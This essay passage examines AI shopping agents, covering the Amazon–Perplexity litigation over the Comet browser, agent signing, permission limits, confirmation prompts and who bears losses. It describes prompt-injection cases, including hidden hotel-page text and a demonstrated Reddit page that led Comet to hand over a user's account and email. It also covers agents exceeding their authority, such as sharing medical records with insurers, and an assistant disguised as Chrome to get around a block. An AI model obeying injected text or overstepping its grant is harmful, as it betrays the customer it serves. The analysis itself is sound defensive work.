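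Legitimate and malicious agents have identical technical characteristics when the customer and the criminal use the same product. Frank Teruel of Arkose Labs, which sells bot protection, made this claim without that condition in ASIS's *Defending Against Online Fraud in the Age of Agentic AI*. That is too strong, since Wang and colleagues could tell the seven products apart. The narrower claim still supports Teruel's practical advice, because a service that blocks all automation will also block real customers.

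Signing would help even if criminals never signed. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a service, 950 for customers and 50 for impostors. If none of them sign, the service has to turn away all 950 customers' agents to stop the 50. If nine in ten of the customers' agents sign, the service can stop the impostors by refusing unsigned agents, and it turns away only 95 customers' agents. This assumes that the service can spot an unsigned agent, which takes the behavioural detection described earlier, with its constant retraining. The service must also admit signed agents, or their makers have no reason to keep signing.

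### Amazon against Perplexity

A user of Perplexity's Comet browser logs in to Amazon as usual, and Comet's assistant then works in the same session. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity, gives Amazon's account of the dispute. In November 2024, Perplexity bought goods for customers through a few of its own Amazon accounts and agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon found Comet's assistant operating in customers' accounts while identifying itself as Chrome. Amazon blocked the assistant, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

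Amazon demanded that the assistant identify itself and that Perplexity respect Amazon's decisions about agents. In its letter, Amazon objected that the assistant might miss the best price and did not offer to add a purchase to an existing delivery. It also cited research showing that attackers could hijack Comet to steal data.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and its Californian counterpart. Amazon could rely on a 2016 Facebook case in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that a platform can withdraw another company's access even when users have shared their credentials with it, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May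 Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that the judge found Amazon had not authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had permitted.

The Ninth Circuit threw out that order on 4 August. According to Rijo (2026), *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the customer's machine. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click, but only the customer's browser contacts Amazon. The judges held that the assistant is a tool, so it is the customer who gains access.

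Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity described the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The court did not choose between the two comparisons, and neither is quite right, since Safari does not choose what to buy and a human shopper could be sued in person.

At the hearing, Amazon's lawyer argued that the customer could not be acting alone, because the shopping stops if someone cuts the connection to Perplexity. Educated Guesswork answers that Perplexity could run a smaller model on the customer's computer, and the shopping would then continue without that connection. But the post adds that an agent's maker could also send the browser commands unrelated to the customer's request. So traffic from a customer's own computer and session does not prove that the customer wanted it.

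The Ninth Circuit's ruling is narrow. The judges said that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including for civil wrongs, and noted that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon has taken that route. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The August decision rested on the record the judges had at the time, so a different account of how Comet works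 could matter.

Amazon also began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse keeps them in secure storage and can use a password without seeing it. Even if Meta is right, Amazon receives the customer's own login and has no record of a separate agent.

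### Who may send software in their place

Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits Comet less well than it fits a company that resells somebody else's goods, because Comet's user already has an Amazon account, pays Amazon directly and could have placed the same order by hand.

Educated Guesswork defends the customer's choice of software. A browser is called a "user agent" because it is supposed to serve the person using it, and people already use it to block ads or change how a page looks without asking the website. If a website's terms could bind the maker of a shopping agent, they could also bind the maker of an ad blocker. The post adds that Amazon has a commercial motive, because sellers pay for prominent places in its search results and an agent can ignore those.

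Amazon has a real security concern, since a hijacked agent could defraud its customers and leave Amazon to deal with the refunds. That concern supports refusing agents that hide or handle passwords badly, but it gives much less reason to refuse an agent that identifies itself, has limited authority and does only what the customer could do themselves. In its letter, Amazon asked for agents to identify themselves and for the right to refuse them, but a shop that refuses every agent gives them little reason to identify themselves.

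After the August ruling, a US service can technically block agents and forbid them in its terms, but it is less able to use hacking law against the maker of an agent that runs on the customer's machine. Part of the legal risk may move to customers. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asked in comments on McCarthy's post whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users. They have agreed to Amazon's terms and, on the court's reasoning, are the ones gaining access.

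### Valid authority, unwanted acts

An agent reads web pages, emails and documents, and text in any of them can redirect it. Current AI models receive the customer's instructions and this material as one stream of text, and they do not reliably keep the two apart. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. In an example from Educated Guesswork, a customer asks for the cheapest hotel room, but the hotel's page contains a sentence, perhaps invisible to people, claiming that the customer has changed their mind and wants a suite.

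A dishonest hotel gains little by deceiving an agent, because it could also lie about its prices to a human guest. The risk grows when an agent reads text from many strangers. On a booking site, one owner's listing could steer the agent away from everybody else's. The browser company Brave demonstrated a more serious case. When a user asked Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to summarise a Reddit page, text on that page led the assistant to hand over the user's Perplexity account and some of their email. Researchers have partial defences against such attacks but no complete one.

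Stronger identity checks do not help against a redirected agent, because the customer did grant its token and every signature is valid. The token shows who granted the authority and how far it extends, but not whether the customer intended a particular act.

Agents can also exceed their authority without an attacker. Educated Guesswork notes that models sometimes misread their instructions, and Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent can overstep even while completing its task. An agent told to find cheaper health insurance, for instance, might send the customer's medical history to ten insurers. A written instruction such as "do not share my records" works only if the agent follows it, so it is less reliable than a service that rejects unauthorized requests.

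### Limits and what they cost

Zhou and Zhang survey ways of keeping agents within bounds, and separate information that may inform a decision from information that can authorise one. An agent can get the price of a room from a web page and a recipient's address from a trusted directory, but neither source should be able to approve a new payment. Some systems enforce this by checking where each sensitive value came from. For example, a bank could refuse a payment if the agent took the account number from an email instead of the customer's saved payees.

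Narrow permissions limit the damage an attacker can do by redirecting an agent. If the agent may spend only $200 at one shop, the attacker cannot make it spend $2,000 or empty a savings account. But narrow permissions are hard to write, because customers state a goal and the agent works out the steps later. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, has another agent review it and sends it to a named recipient. Permission to read the records does not cover passing them to an outside processing service, sharing the draft with the reviewer or sending the result. If the customer leaves out one of these permissions, the agent gets stuck, and a customer who tires of this may grant everything.

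Expiry causes a similar problem for slow tasks, because the agent needs a new grant whenever the old one runs out. Even with expiry, an agent may prepare a message while it has permission and send it after the customer has withdrawn that permission, unless the service checks again before sending. Narrow permissions can also be harmful in combination. An agent allowed to read bank statements and send email could email the statements to a stranger, so some systems keep a history of the session and reject forbidden combinations.

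Asking the customer to confirm serious actions is the best protection against a redirected agent, provided the customer reads the requests, which becomes less likely as they pile up. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day and one is harmful. A customer who has to approve all 100 might notice the harmful one 10 per cent of the time. Now suppose software picks out only the three riskiest for approval, and includes the harmful one 80 per cent of the time. If the customer notices it in 90 per cent of those cases, they stop it 72 per cent of the time overall. These figures are illustrative, but this is why recent designs try to ask less often.

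Zhou and Zhang describe several such designs. One applies the customer's standing rules first and asks the customer only about anything they don't permit. Others learn a customer's preferences and predict their answer. Prediction interrupts the customer less often than rules do, but the software then attributes to the customer a decision they never made.

A confirmation also has to come from outside the agent. A hijacked agent that writes its own summary could describe a transfer as a refund. The bank should therefore write the request shown on the customer's phone from the transaction itself, as in the debt settlement described earlier.

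Logs alone do not prevent harm, because somebody has to read them, usually after the harm is done. Detailed logs also gather a customer's messages, purchases and finances in one place, which makes the logs attractive to thieves.

### Who pays for a mistake

There is no settled rule for who bears the loss when an authorised agent makes a mistake. In the August ruling, the judges decided only who gains access under hacking law, so although they treated the agent as the customer's tool, they did not make the customer responsible for its errors. Companies that sell agents often assign responsibility in their own terms. Grok Bot's terms make subscribers legally responsible for its calls, and Amazon complains in its letter that Perplexity's terms disclaim responsibility for data security.

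A fairer principle would put the loss on whoever could most easily have prevented it. The table applies that principle, but courts may not follow it.

| What goes wrong | What the records show | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys what the customer asked for, and the customer regrets it | Purchase matches the instruction | Customer |
| The agent goes beyond its grant and the service allows it | Request is wider than the grant | Service |
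| The agent misreads the instruction but stays within its grant | Purchase and instruction differ | Agent's maker |
| Text on a web page redirects the agent | An ordinary-looking purchase | Agent's maker, or the website that carried the text |
| An impostor takes over the account and creates the grant | A valid grant that the customer denies making | Service |

The case in the fourth row is the hardest to prove. Unless the agent kept a copy of the page, the customer's only evidence that they wanted a cheap room and not a suite is their own word. A customer who lent the agent a password is in an even weaker position, because the service's records then don't show that an agent was involved in any of the five cases.

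### Customers without a suitable device

Delegation as described so far requires the customer to log in with a passkey, understand a list of permissions and answer a prompt on a phone. Some customers have no smartphone, share one with relatives, or cannot see or understand the prompt. They include many of the people who would benefit most from an agent that waits on hold and fills in forms.

A relative often takes over the customer's phone and approves everything, so the bank records the customer's consent to decisions that somebody else made. It would be better for banks to extend what some already do for carers and register the relative under their own name, with their own key and limits. The relative could then authorise an agent within those limits, and the bank's record would name the customer, the relative and the agent. However, the standards for such chains of authority are not ready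 for general use.

Stricter technical checks may shut out people with old computers or home-made accessibility tools if a service accepts only recent devices or only agents signed by large platforms. Educated Guesswork raises this objection to any scheme that lets websites verify which software a visitor runs.

These customers need a route staffed by people, such as a branch or a telephone line, and impostors will try it because it is easier. A service can limit the harm by calling back on a number it already holds, allowing only small transactions immediately and delaying larger requests by a few days. The delays affect customers who have no other way in, including some who need the money that day.
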